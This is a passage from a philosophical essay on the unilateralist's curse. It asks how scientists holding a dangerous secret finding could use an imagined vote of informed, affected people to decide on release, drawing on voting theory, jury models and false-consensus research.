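Robert Shope named the underlying mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Philosophers often explain a claim by saying what would happen if some condition were met. The explanation fails if meeting the condition would change whether the claim is true. For example, nobody can find out whether a child is asleep by working out what she would say if someone shook her and asked. She would truthfully say she was awake, even if she had been asleep until the shaking woke her.

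Imagining that people know a secret is risky in the same way, because much of what makes release good or bad depends on the secret being kept until then. The harm of publishing the HIV method depends on attackers not already having it, and the benefit depends on defenders not having it either, so both disappear if we imagine that everyone knows it. The insiders avoid this problem by asking how informed people would vote on release in the actual world, where the method is still secret. They can then also count the wishes of people who would rather not know. Someone who had learned that a terrible virus was easy to make could no longer be spared the worry, but she could still vote to spare her actual self.

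The imagined voters may also acquire interests that they don't have in real life. A voter who imagined keeping a dangerous secret for years might want it published just to stop being a target. Another might see a way to profit from it and vote to keep it unpublished. The insiders learn nothing from either motive about the interests of the real public, which has no secret to keep or exploit. Both motives disappear if each voter learns the content, votes and then forgets it, because she has nothing to gain or lose from having known it.

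Changes in the voters' values and feelings are harder to deal with. Asking about the actual world settles what the voters are judging, but they still judge it as people who have learned the secret. Suppose researchers find that a popular painkiller works only because patients believe in it. Publishing this would take away relief that millions of people value. Patients who learned the truth might be furious that they had paid for an inert pill, and vote to expose it. They would be voting on the actual world, and might understand that other patients would suffer, but their anger comes from knowing the secret. The actual patients, who don't know it, might care much more about their pain.

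Fear can change a result in the same way, even when nobody makes a factual mistake. Suppose that releasing a finding would do 10 units of good and 8 of harm, and that all the informed voters know this. People differ in how heavily they weigh harm against good. Someone who gives harm a weight of w votes for release if 8w is less than 10, or w is below 1.25. If 55% of people have weights below 1.25, release wins.

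Now suppose that reading about the finding frightens everyone and raises each person's weight by a fifth. People whose weights were between about 1.04 and 1.25 switch to opposing release. If they make up 10% of the electorate, support falls to 45% and release loses. The insiders were right to ask about the actual world, and the voters answered correctly given how they felt. The finding would do as much good and harm as before, and the outcome changed only because the insiders imagined the voters as informed.

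The insiders should not necessarily ignore that fear. A person who has never thought about an epidemic may give too little weight to harm, and being frightened may be part of understanding what an epidemic is. Railton's approach gives this view some support, since it consults an informed self on the grounds that information improves what people want as well as what they believe. But some fear comes from a vivid description and has little to do with the size of the danger. If that fear wore off after a month, the same voters would reject release on the first day and approve it on the thirtieth. Bostrom and colleagues do not specify which day's vote should count, and the insiders have no neutral reason to prefer one.

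The insiders could avoid the choice by changing only what the voters believe and leaving their values as they were. The imagined voters would then have the public's present attitudes to risk and the experts' knowledge of the virus. In the example, the insiders would count the 55% and release the finding. This works well where people have settled attitudes, but many have never considered how much danger they would accept for a better chance of a vaccine and would form a view only when they faced a real case, so they may have no earlier values for the insiders to hold fixed. The insiders can at least ask everyone else about their attitudes, because a general question about risks and vaccines, unlike a question about airborne HIV, would not reveal the finding.

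## Who votes in the imagined ballot, and does its result bind anyone?

An HIV scientist has to decide whose votes to count before she can predict how informed people would vote. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people who could release the finding, then give reasons for adding some voters and removing others. They argue for counting only those able to act because this group is often easy to identify, but that is doubtful when the finding is secret. Rotblat could not have listed the physicists who had noticed what he had about uranium. An instruction to count "everybody in the world" would at least be clear.

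### Reasons to add voters and reasons to remove them

Suppose three people could carry out a project and two of them favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect think it would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might be morally better to hold or imagine a vote among the millions. They also consider letting everyone competent to evaluate the project vote, which in the HIV case would bring in virologists and epidemiologists from other institutions.

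Counting only those able to act may also skew the vote, because some people lack the means only because they thought the project was a bad idea. In the earlier model, suppose five countries each estimate the value of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and only those that like the idea build the aircraft. If the true value is −1, at least one country builds them 57.8% of the time. Every country with aircraft is in favour, so a vote among them always passes and prevents nothing. A vote among all five would wrongly approve the scheme only about 3% of the time. Likewise, a laboratory that turned down a line of research as too dangerous has no finding to publish, so insiders who count only those able to publish would miss an opinion they need.

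The argument for removing voters also uses an example from climate engineering. In it, four of five capable nations agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair to let the fifth influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom to decide. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept such votes.

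Neither reason applies well to an imagined ballot. Excluding a country from a vote it has never heard of cannot encourage it to cooperate. And if only those who give up some power may vote, outsiders cannot, because they have no power over the release to give up. Their claim to a vote is that they will live with the consequences.

### Everyone who might be affected

Political theorists call this claim the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The principle is hard to apply because who is affected, and therefore who can vote, may depend on the result. If the HIV scientists stay silent, their decision may affect hardly anyone, but if they publish, it may affect everyone.

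Robert Goodin avoided this circle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) by reading the principle very broadly. His *Democratically Binding* (2011) restates the principle to say that a decision belongs to everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect. He concludes that nearly everybody in the world should vote on nearly everything. He argues that including people with no stake does no harm, because if people vote on their interests, those with none in the matter will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

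In real politics, Goodin's worldwide electorate faces obstacles such as language and the power of existing states, but an insider can imagine it as easily as a small one. She can even include people who are not yet born. Goodin notes that future people cannot vote, and suggests that we treat their interests as we treat those of young children, by appointing guardians. A good guardian knows the other person's interests and is willing to act on them when her own differ. We usually choose someone close to the person. An insider who imagines a worldwide vote makes herself guardian of everyone, though she is not close to most of them and publishing may help her career.

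*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to set the boundaries between democratic groups. This is less of a drawback for an insider, who needs one electorate for every finding. If that electorate is always everybody, she cannot adjust it to get the answer she wants.

*Defining the demos* rejects the approach altogether. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, and that we should protect those affected by limiting what any group may do to others, just as we limit what one person may do. The HIV scientists would then need no worldwide ballot, because no vote could give them the right to expose strangers to a serious risk of injury. This protects people from reckless publication but gives less guidance when withholding the finding is also dangerous,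 for example because a vaccine depends on it.

### Voters who would misuse the finding

If everyone affected can vote, the voters include people who would use the virus as a weapon. Insiders could not safely brief these people for a real vote, but they can include them in an imagined one because imaginary voters cannot leak anything. It is unclear whether these people's votes should count.

Whether a would-be attacker's vote counts depends on what the voters are asked. If they are asked whether release would be good for the world, someone who wants the virus for an attack is not answering the question, and the insiders can ignore him. If they are asked to vote on their own interests, the insiders lose that reason for ignoring him, because he has interests like anyone else. Counting would-be attackers would hardly affect a worldwide vote, because they are few. It could matter a great deal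 if the insiders counted only, say, the governments able to make the virus, since some of those might want it for their arsenals.

Voters can also have bad aims without recognising them. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves when he likes. But if the bosses believe they are serving the common good, they may follow the principle of conformity and stay together. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a norm of deferring to those able to act can strengthen groups that are already too powerful.

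### Ellsberg's two electorates

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same worry to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Pentagon Papers* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2007) reports that 36 analysts, half of them serving military officers, wrote the history, and that only 15 copies existed. Ellsberg worked on it for several months and copied it in 1969.

Ellsberg's recollection supports the presumption that most people with access would have voted against the leak. In his *Eulogy for Tony Russo*, he describes telling Russo, who had until recently held a top secret clearance, about a study that revealed high-level lying. Russo said Ellsberg should put it out. Ellsberg says he never heard anyone else with that background suggest this, before or since.

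Still, people who keep quiet at work may vote differently in a secret ballot, especially when speaking out could mean prison. Robert McNamara, who had commissioned the study as Secretary of Defense, privately told a *New York Times* columnist the day after the first instalment appeared that the *Times* should keep publishing. Melvin Laird, who held the post in 1971, later said he was glad the study was public. The vote among officials may have been closer than their conduct suggests, though these are only two men, and both were reacting to a leak that had already happened.

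A poll from 25–28 June 1971 gives better evidence about informed citizens. Gallup (2021) reports that 57% of American adults had heard or read about the newspaper articles. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and about 30% thought they had done wrong. Even Republicans in this group approved by 50% to 36%.

The poll was almost an informed vote. Gallup asked about the newspapers, not about Ellsberg, and did so after nearly two weeks of coverage, when people could see that nothing terrible had happened. Few had read much of the study, because the *Times* printed only about 5% of it, by the study director's estimate. Gallup also didn't ask people in Vietnam, who had the most at stake.

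On this evidence, Ellsberg should have kept quiet if he counted officials' votes, and could have gone ahead if he counted those of informed Americans. Bostrom and colleagues say that a broader electorate may avoid the unpalatable conclusion that he should not have leaked. But that means using the answer to choose the voters, and we need a ballot only if we don't already know whether the leak was right, in which case we can't use the leak to decide which ballot to trust.

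An insider with a new finding will be tempted to reason in the same way, and if all insiders do so, the unilateralist's curse returns. Suppose there are three plausible electorates, only one of which would favour release, and five insiders each pick one at random. The chance that at least one insider picks the electorate that favours release is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. Insiders who choose the electorate they agree with will do no better. So insiders need to settle whose votes count before any of them has a finding to publish, perhaps as a custom of their profession.

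A reader's comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects instead that the case does not fit the model at all. The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but many of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. If so, the officials' votes would have shared a bias towards secrecy, and counting more of them would not have removed it. This is a good reason to look beyond the insiders whenever a finding might embarrass them. It applies less to airborne HIV, where the scientists have a reason to hide their accident but could also gain a famous paper by publishing.

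A yes-or-no ballot also leaves out what Ellsberg did. He first offered the papers to Henry Kissinger and to senators, who did not take them up, and he held back four volumes of diplomatic history so that nobody could accuse him of harming peace talks. Informed voters might well have preferred that partial release to publishing everything or nothing.

### Insiders can supply the facts but not everyone's values

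Imagined outsiders know only what the insider knows, so they cannot fulfil any hope that a wider electorate will notice what the experts have missed. They can bring different values, provided that the insider knows what those values are.

The choice of voters can change the result even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the earlier example, where release does 10 units of good and 8 of harm, a voter favours release if she gives harm a weight below 1.25. If most of the scientists give it a weight of 1.1 and most of the public a weight of 1.5, the scientists will vote to publish and the public will vote against. The groups differ because the scientists are more willing to take a risk, not because they have made a mistake that further research could correct. Most of the people exposed to that risk are not scientists.

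A surgeon knows far better than her patient how likely an operation is to kill him, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk he should run to walk again. The HIV scientists likewise have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept, which is the strongest reason for imagining a vote among the people affected.

Giving each person one vote may still be a poor way to register what people stand to lose. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes two versions of the principle, one that gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part and one that gives each person influence in proportion to their stake. Suppose publication would benefit 60 people by one unit each and harm another 40 by three units each. If everyone votes in their own interest, publication wins by 60 to 40 when votes are equal, despite doing twice as much harm as good, but loses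 by 120 to 60 when votes are proportional to stakes.

The proportional version gives the better answer here, but to use it an insider would have to estimate everyone's gains and losses and add them up. She would then be relying on her own estimate of the value of release, which is what causes the curse. Equal votes are cruder, but they leave less room for her own optimism.

### What authority an imagined result has

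Even if the scientists choose the right voters and predict their votes perfectly, nobody will have voted. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), made the standard objection to arguments of this kind. John Rawls had defended two principles of justice on the grounds that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of real contract.

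Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. It's no use telling him that he would have agreed if someone had raised the possibility beforehand. He didn't agree, and if throwing in the hand is fair, the reasons have nothing to do with what he would have said. In the same way, if informed people would vote to publish the HIV paper, they would presumably have reasons. The insiders could consider those reasons directly, and on Dworkin's view the imagined vote adds nothing to them.

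Dworkin allows one exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may justify a transfusion by saying that the man would have consented. The insiders can't ask the public about airborne HIV either, but their case differs because Dworkin's patient already has a will that favours the transfusion, and he would have agreed if the doctor could have asked him as he was. The public has no view about a virus it has never heard of, and would form one only after learning something new. The doctor also treats one man according to that man's wishes, whereas a majority vote exposes the minority to the virus too, although they would have refused even in the imagined ballot.

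Bostrom and colleagues do not discuss Dworkin, but they could answer him by pointing out that they never claim an imagined vote amounts to consent. They defend their norms by the results they expect if everyone follows them. A rule consequentialist, who thinks that right acts are those permitted by the rules with the best consequences, could treat such a norm as a genuine moral principle. People with other moral theories could treat it as a guide to acting for the common good. In a 2013 note, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, on which one person has authority over another if the other will better follow the reasons he already has by obeying than by relying on his own judgement.

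The reply succeeds against the poker example. The imagined vote is useful because five insiders who each consider the reasons directly will reach five different conclusions, and the most optimistic of them will publish. If a rule has them all predict the same vote instead, their decisions will be more alike, provided that they can predict it. The rule is worth following even if no one has promised anything.

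Because the vote is imagined, there are also limits to what it can justify. The rule binds the insiders, who can accept it as a check on their own errors. If the predicted answer is no, they give up a paper they might have published, and they can hardly complain that the public never voted. But a predicted yes exposes strangers to a risk, and the insiders cannot tell them that they agreed to it, only that the procedure usually turns out well. That defence is acceptable for many risky decisions, but not to anyone who thinks people must actually consent to a serious danger.

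Defending the rule by its results also changes the case for a wide electorate. If the aim is good decisions, the people affected get a vote because their welfare is part of what makes a decision good, and because a rule that consults their attitudes to risk is more likely to serve that welfare. They do not get one simply because it is their right. A rule consequentialist would therefore have to count only virologists if doing so led to better results.

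### Majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

The insiders also need to decide how many votes are enough. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple majority but note that its well-known problems may be a reason to use another procedure. Goodin thinks supermajorities are more democratic for "big decisions" such as amending a constitution, and where a lasting minority needs protection.

For five voters in the earlier model, the choice works out as follows:

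| Votes needed for release | Wrongful release, V* = −1 | Wrongful silence, V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The top row shows the unilateralist's curse, and in the bottom row every voter has a veto. If good and bad findings are equally common, requiring four votes instead of three reduces the expected harm once a wrongful release is more than about 5 times as bad as a wrongful silence. Requiring all five votes is better than requiring four only when a wrongful release is about 150 times as bad. An irreversible epidemic could conceivably be that bad, but voters who already considered irreversibility when judging the finding should not count it again in the threshold.

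A veto makes no sense in an imagined electorate of billions, because somebody will always object and the rule would amount to a ban on publication. A two-thirds rule is more workable. It also suits an imaginary vote better than a simple majority would, because an insider who slightly overestimates support will less often publish against the wishes of an actual majority.

### People who were right to defy the majority

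Raising the threshold strengthens an old objection to the principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds several examples to Galileo and Ellsberg, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom.

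In some of these cases, the result again depends on who votes. Voters in a slave state would probably have opposed Tubman, but enslaved people had no vote, and a ballot of everyone affected would at least have counted them. Semmelweis's case is harder to explain this way, because the doctors who rejected his advice were the competent judges of his day. An imagined vote of fully informed doctors might have supported him, but he could have predicted that only by assuming he was right.

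Bostrom and colleagues reply that people forget the failures. This reply is weaker than it looks, because they allow that the failures may have been more frequent but less extreme than the successes. If nine lone acts each do one unit of harm and a tenth does 20 units of good, most of the acts fail but the world still gains 11 units. The reply is more persuasive for pathogens, because the extreme outcomes there are likely to be bad.

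The 2013 version also considers luck. A gambler who bets irrationally on the dice may win, but that doesn't show he bet well. Luck would be a poor explanation for centuries of separate wins, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the bets may have been correlated, so that humanity in effect made one large bet on science and happened to win. If so, people today can adopt the principle without worrying about the past. But the principle might instead remove a useful counterweight to excessive deference, in which case they say adopting it would be like putting a new boot on the left foot and keeping an old moccasin on the right.

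They think this deference has weakened in science, where prizes now go to whoever is original and first. According to the essay, however, dissenters are still held back by lawsuits, lost funding and loyalty to friends, and most fields would benefit if more people acted alone. It makes an exception for weapons technology, though it argues that the dangers there are already well understood and that altruists acting alone add little to them. The mousepox and horsepox papers are evidence against that last claim, since in both cases well-meaning scientists published work that other experts thought dangerous.

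Both sides could accept Armstrong's view that the answer depends on which institutions are already in place. A market needs entrepreneurs to pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and most of those ideas do fail. If founders deferred to an imagined majority vote, there would be few new companies. Society can tolerate the failures because investors and customers stop them from spreading. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, since countries usually negotiate such matters until every powerful party at least grudgingly accepts the result. The negotiating countries are a real electorate of a sort, though weak ones can be overruled.

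He is less confident about research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Such reviewers may know the science well and still accept more risk than the public would. Insiders who imagined a vote among their colleagues would have the same problem.

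## Can insiders predict how informed people would vote?

An insider who imagines a vote must predict its result, whichever electorate she chooses. The norm that Bostrom and colleagues suggest for insiders who cannot talk to one another works only if they predict accurately, or at least if the most hopeful insiders realise how hopeful they are. These conditions are harder to meet than they seem. An insider without separate evidence of what others think can reason flawlessly, know that she is probably more hopeful than her colleagues, and still act exactly as she would have without the norm.

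### An imagined vote can repeat the insider's own opinion

Bostrom and colleagues make the assumptions needed to show this elsewhere in the same article, where they work out how cautious a rational insider should be. They assume that the true value V* of a finding follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so an insider thinks a finding equally likely to be good or bad before she examines it. As in the earlier model, her estimate is the true value plus an independent error with variance 1. Bostrom and colleagues do not apply these assumptions to the imagined vote, but doing so takes only a few lines.

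Suppose that an insider's estimate is x. Findings vary in value exactly as much as her errors vary in size, so she should put half of x down to the finding and half to her own error. Her best guess at V* is therefore x/2. Another person's estimate is V* plus a fresh error that averages zero, so her best guess at that is the same:

E(another person's estimate | x) = E(V* | x) = x/2.

The other person's estimate varies around x/2 with a variance of 1.5, which is 0.5 for her remaining doubt about V* and 1 for the new error. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the chance that this person favours release is

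Φ(x/2 ÷ √1.5) ≈ Φ(0.41x).

This is above one half exactly when x is above zero. Because the model is symmetrical about zero, the same is true for a majority of five insiders and for a very large informed electorate whose errors cancel out. That electorate favours release whenever V* is positive, which the insider thinks has probability Φ(0.71x). If her estimate is 1, she gives each colleague a 66% chance of agreeing with her and the large electorate a 76% chance.

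So the insider predicts a favourable majority exactly when she favours release herself. Five insiders who follow the norm faithfully will act just as they would without it. For a finding with V* = −1, at least one of them will publish 57.8% of the time, whereas a real majority vote would wrongly approve release only 3.1% of the time. The real vote errs less often because it combines all five estimates, while each insider bases her imagined vote on her own estimate alone.

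The condition about optimists does not prevent this. The insider whose estimate is 1 expects her average colleague to be at 0.5, and thinks it 66% likely that any given colleague is less hopeful than she is. She knows she is probably at the optimistic end, but she publishes anyway because she expects most of the others to be mildly in favour. She would hold back only if she believed that most of them were against publishing.

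Correcting for her general optimism is not enough either. Suppose she has learned from experience that her estimates run one unit too high on average, and she subtracts one from each. Her estimates are then unbiased, but five unbiased judges, each acting alone, still release the V* = −1 finding 57.8% of the time. The curse comes from whoever happens to overestimate this finding, who may be cautious about everything else.

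### Evidence that separates the vote from her own view

The imagined vote becomes useful again when the insider knows something about other people's views besides her own reaction. Suppose each of the five insiders gets an independent estimate from one other person who understands the finding and has promised to keep it secret. If each insider then predicts the vote from the average of the two estimates, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 58% to 34%. With two such people per insider, it falls to 19%. A little consultation therefore reduces the risk of wrongful release a lot, but each extra person told might leak the finding.

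Sometimes there is public evidence of how informed people would vote. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues note that the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A biologist who made a worrying discovery in that field during those months could tell, without asking anyone, that many of her peers preferred to wait.

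Evidence about the public's values also works, and an insider can collect it without mentioning the finding. Suppose surveys show that the public would accept a risky publication only if its benefits exceeded its harms by at least one unit. An insider should then predict approval only if her own estimate is above 2, since she expects the true value to be half her estimate. Five insiders who reason this way release the V* = −1 finding less than 1% of the time, and at least one of them publishes a finding worth +2 about 97% of the time. This is the most favourable case for the imagined vote, because the insider's prediction differs from her own opinion for a reason she can check.

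A pessimistic starting point has a similar effect. If insiders know that findings which alarm their discoverers are worth −1 on average, their best guess at V* becomes (x − 1)/2, and they predict that the large electorate will approve only when x is above 1. The chance of wrongly releasing a V* = −1 finding drops to 10.9%, and the chance of wrongly withholding a V* = +1 finding rises from almost nothing to 3.1%. But few dangerous findings have a known outcome from which to calculate the average, and an insider who picks −1 because it sounds prudent is choosing to publish less without evidence that such findings are that harmful.

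She could also keep the neutral starting point and demand more confidence. Instead of publishing whenever a favourable majority is more likely than not, she publishes only when she is, say, 80% sure of it. For five insiders and a large informed electorate, the results are as follows:

| Confidence required | Estimate needed | Wrongful release, V* = −1 | Wrongful silence, V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
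| 50% | 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 1.2% | 31.1% |

At 80%, the two mistakes are about equally common, and each is roughly twice as common as under a real vote of the five. That is a good result for insiders who can't communicate. At 90%, the insiders lose nearly a third of the good findings.

The rule assumes that people's confidence is informative, and research gives this assumption mixed support. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports that people answering two-choice questions feel surer of an answer the more other people choose it, even when the popular answer is wrong. An insider's own confidence is therefore a clue to how others would vote. But on questions that most people get wrong, the surest respondents are the most likely to be mistaken, so a confident insider may correctly predict a majority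 that has misjudged the danger.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

The table does not show how much confidence insiders should require, but they can work it out. An insider's choice matters only if nobody else releases the finding, because her silence changes nothing if a colleague publishes it. She should therefore estimate the value of release assuming that all the others have looked at the same finding and decided against releasing it.

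Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best rule of this kind for insiders who cannot communicate but who all follow the same rule and know it. Each publishes only if her estimate exceeds a threshold, which is 0.54 when there are two insiders and 1 when there are four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. An insider whose estimate is exactly at the threshold is indifferent, because the good she sees in the finding is just offset by what the others' silence tells her. For the findings used so far, the thresholds have these effects:

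| Insiders | Threshold | Wrongful release, V* = −1 | The same without a threshold | Wrongful silence, V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 12.0% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.8% | 49.9% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 8.0% | 57.8% | 5.1% |

An insider who prefers to think about votes can convert the thresholds into how sure she must be, before publishing, that a majority of informed people would favour it. She must be 65% sure when there are two insiders, 76% sure when there are four, and 79% sure when there are five. Imagining the vote can therefore largely replace the full calculation, provided that she requires more confidence when there are more insiders. To do this, she needs to know roughly how many there are, which Rotblat, for example, did not.

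She runs into a puzzle if she instead applies the decisive case to the plain norm, under which each of the five insiders publishes on any positive estimate. Her choice then matters only if the other four have negative estimates. She would lose that vote four to one, so she should stay silent however hopeful she is. But her colleagues can reason the same way. If they all stay silent regardless of their estimates, she learns nothing from their silence and must again rely on her own judgement.

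Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed the same problem in juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may therefore infer that the others know better, and so vote to convict too. If jurors reason this way, the unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and larger juries may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

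*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the argument to the HIV scientists, whose finding stays secret only if they all stay silent. It uses a simpler model, in which publication is equally likely to be good or bad and each scientist has a favourable or unfavourable impression that is correct with probability p. If p is 75%, everyone acts on her impression, and only one of five scientists publishes, that scientist should put the chance that publication is good at 1 in 28.

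The puzzle has a solution in which scientists act partly at random. Those with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one publish with some probability s. The value of s has to leave them indifferent in the decisive case, so that nobody gains by changing her behaviour. With n scientists and equally bad mistakes, this requires

p(1 − ps)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)s)^(n−1).

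The left side is proportional to the chance that publication is good, given one favourable impression and silence from everybody else, and the right side to the chance that it is bad. For p = 75%, s comes to 43% with five scientists and 15% with fifteen. In game theory this is an equilibrium, and the results compare with those of other rules as follows:

| Rule | Five scientists: wrongful release | Five: wrongful silence | Fifteen: wrongful release | Fifteen: wrongful silence |
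|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her impression | 76.3% | 0.1% | 98.7% | almost 0 |
| Equilibrium | 43.3% | 14.4% | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

With rational scientists, the chance of a wrongful release levels off at about 42% as the group grows, rather than approaching certainty. They still do much worse than voters. They also do worse than the insiders with thresholds, mainly because favourable impressions in this model don't vary in strength. A scientist can't hold back when she is mildly hopeful and publish when she is very hopeful, so she has to randomise. In practice, people can usually tell mild hope from strong hope, and a threshold is also easier to defend to colleagues than a coin toss.

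In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues consider almost the same example, with a green light that is right 75% of the time instead of the favourable impression. They add that game theory mainly shows that a solution exists, and that finding it still requires estimating how many agents there are and how often they are wrong.

Experiments suggest that people can partly do this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey had groups of three or six people decide by majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. This was roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted, although the groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Research cited in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* suggests that firms bidding in US federal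 auctions also allow for the related winner's curse.

In *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (2014), Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues ran committees of three and seven people in Mexico City. Under one of their rules, a single vote for an option was enough for it to win, which is close to the insiders' position. Members could pay for a clue about which option was better. They tried to offset the rule's bias, but many voted without buying a clue when the theory predicted that they would abstain. The best explanation, in the researchers' model, was that about 40% of members treated their own hunches as information. The paper also cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people found it particularly hard to reason about the case where their vote decides the outcome. Insiders are unlikely to do better if they have a hunch about airborne HIV, no practice at such reasoning and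 a paper they want to publish.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds that when jurors can communicate, or when a mistrial is possible, there are conditions under which jurors do best to vote as they honestly judge and unanimity outperforms every other rule. Communication could help insiders in the same way. The possibility of a mistrial could not, because a divided jury's case can be tried again, while one scientist who publishes makes the decision for all of them.

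### How people predict the choices of others

Most insiders will skip these calculations and simply ask themselves what other people would say. Ross, Greene and House (1977) studied this kind of prediction in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice. On average, students who chose an option thought 65.7% of their peers would choose it too, while those who rejected it thought 48.5% would choose it.

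An imagined vote does not require the exact percentage, because the insider only needs to know which side would win. The study's results look different when we read them this way:

| Option in the story | Share who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use a filmed remark in an advertisement | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
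| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote for one side in a referendum on space exploration | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

In the supermarket and referendum stories, both groups were right on average about which option most students preferred. In the term paper story, the minority who wanted group work wrongly expected most people to agree with them. In the speeding story, both groups, even the students who would have gone to court, wrongly expected most people to pay the fine.

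The referendum is the closest of the four to an insider's task, and it showed the smallest bias. Students in the minority overestimated their support by about eight points but still expected to lose. False consensus would lead to wrong predictions mainly in close votes. If 30% of informed people would favour releasing a finding, an insider could overestimate that figure by as much as 19 points and still correctly predict defeat.

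The effect was stronger when the choice affected the students personally. Ross and colleagues asked 80 other students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. When the board read "Repent", exactly half agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of people would do so, and those who refused estimated 23.3%, so each group thought most people would choose as it had. Similarly, five insiders who disagree about a finding could each imagine how informed people would vote and conclude that most would side with her.

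Robyn Dawes objected that the students were not necessarily making a mistake. A person's own choice is a sample of one, and if she knows little else about a population, she should use that sample to adjust her estimate. Someone who draws a blue chip from an urn should expect it to hold more blue chips than someone who has drawn nothing. The insider who infers x/2 from x reasons the same way. Some of what looks like egotism in the 1977 data is therefore sound inference. In the derivation, the imagined vote fails even though nobody is biased.

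*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) tested whether people give their own opinions too much weight when they estimate how many others agree with them. In the study, 122 Brown University undergraduates agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, then estimated what percentage of the general population would agree with each. A student shows a truly false consensus effect if she overestimates agreement more for statements she endorses than for those she rejects. The average correlation between endorsing a statement and overestimating its popularity was 0.16. This effect is modest, but warning students about the bias did not reduce it, nor did showing them the true percentage after every estimate, nor did doing both. In a later experiment, the bias persisted even when students had seen unanimous answers from 20 randomly chosen people.

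Telling the students explicitly which way they would err made no measurable difference. This suggests that optimists may not correct for their optimism even when someone points it out.

Over-projection would not affect an insider whose only evidence is her own estimate, because her predicted vote already follows her opinion. It harms an insider who has other evidence and gives it too little weight. For example, insiders who know that alarming findings are worth −1 on average should weigh that knowledge and their own estimate equally. If they give their own estimate twice as much weight as that knowledge, they will publish whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5 instead of 1, and the chance of a wrongful release nearly triples, from 10.9% to 29.2%. They still keep most of what the evidence had gained them over acting alone.

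The effect is well established. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reviews the later research, including a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect. In *Reconstructing individual responses to direct questions*, people estimated how others would answer 27 questions. Their estimates differed by 1.2 standard deviations depending on their own answers, a gap large enough that the researchers used such estimates to recover answers people might want to hide. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* stresses that the effect is relative, so someone who shows it need not believe that she is in the majority, only that her view is more common than her opponents think.

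Zubrod and colleagues describe research by Furnas and LaPira, published in 2024, which found that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites perceived public opinion in ways that reflected their own views, even though knowing public opinion is part of their work. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of how Germans discussed the refugee crisis, found that the truly false consensus effect was 1.25 standard deviations stronger among people whose surroundings confirmed their opinions than among people who mostly met disagreement. Members of a laboratory sworn to secrecy about a finding talk about it only with one another, so if they happen to agree, they will probably overestimate how many outsiders would agree with them.

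### Predicting people who do not yet know

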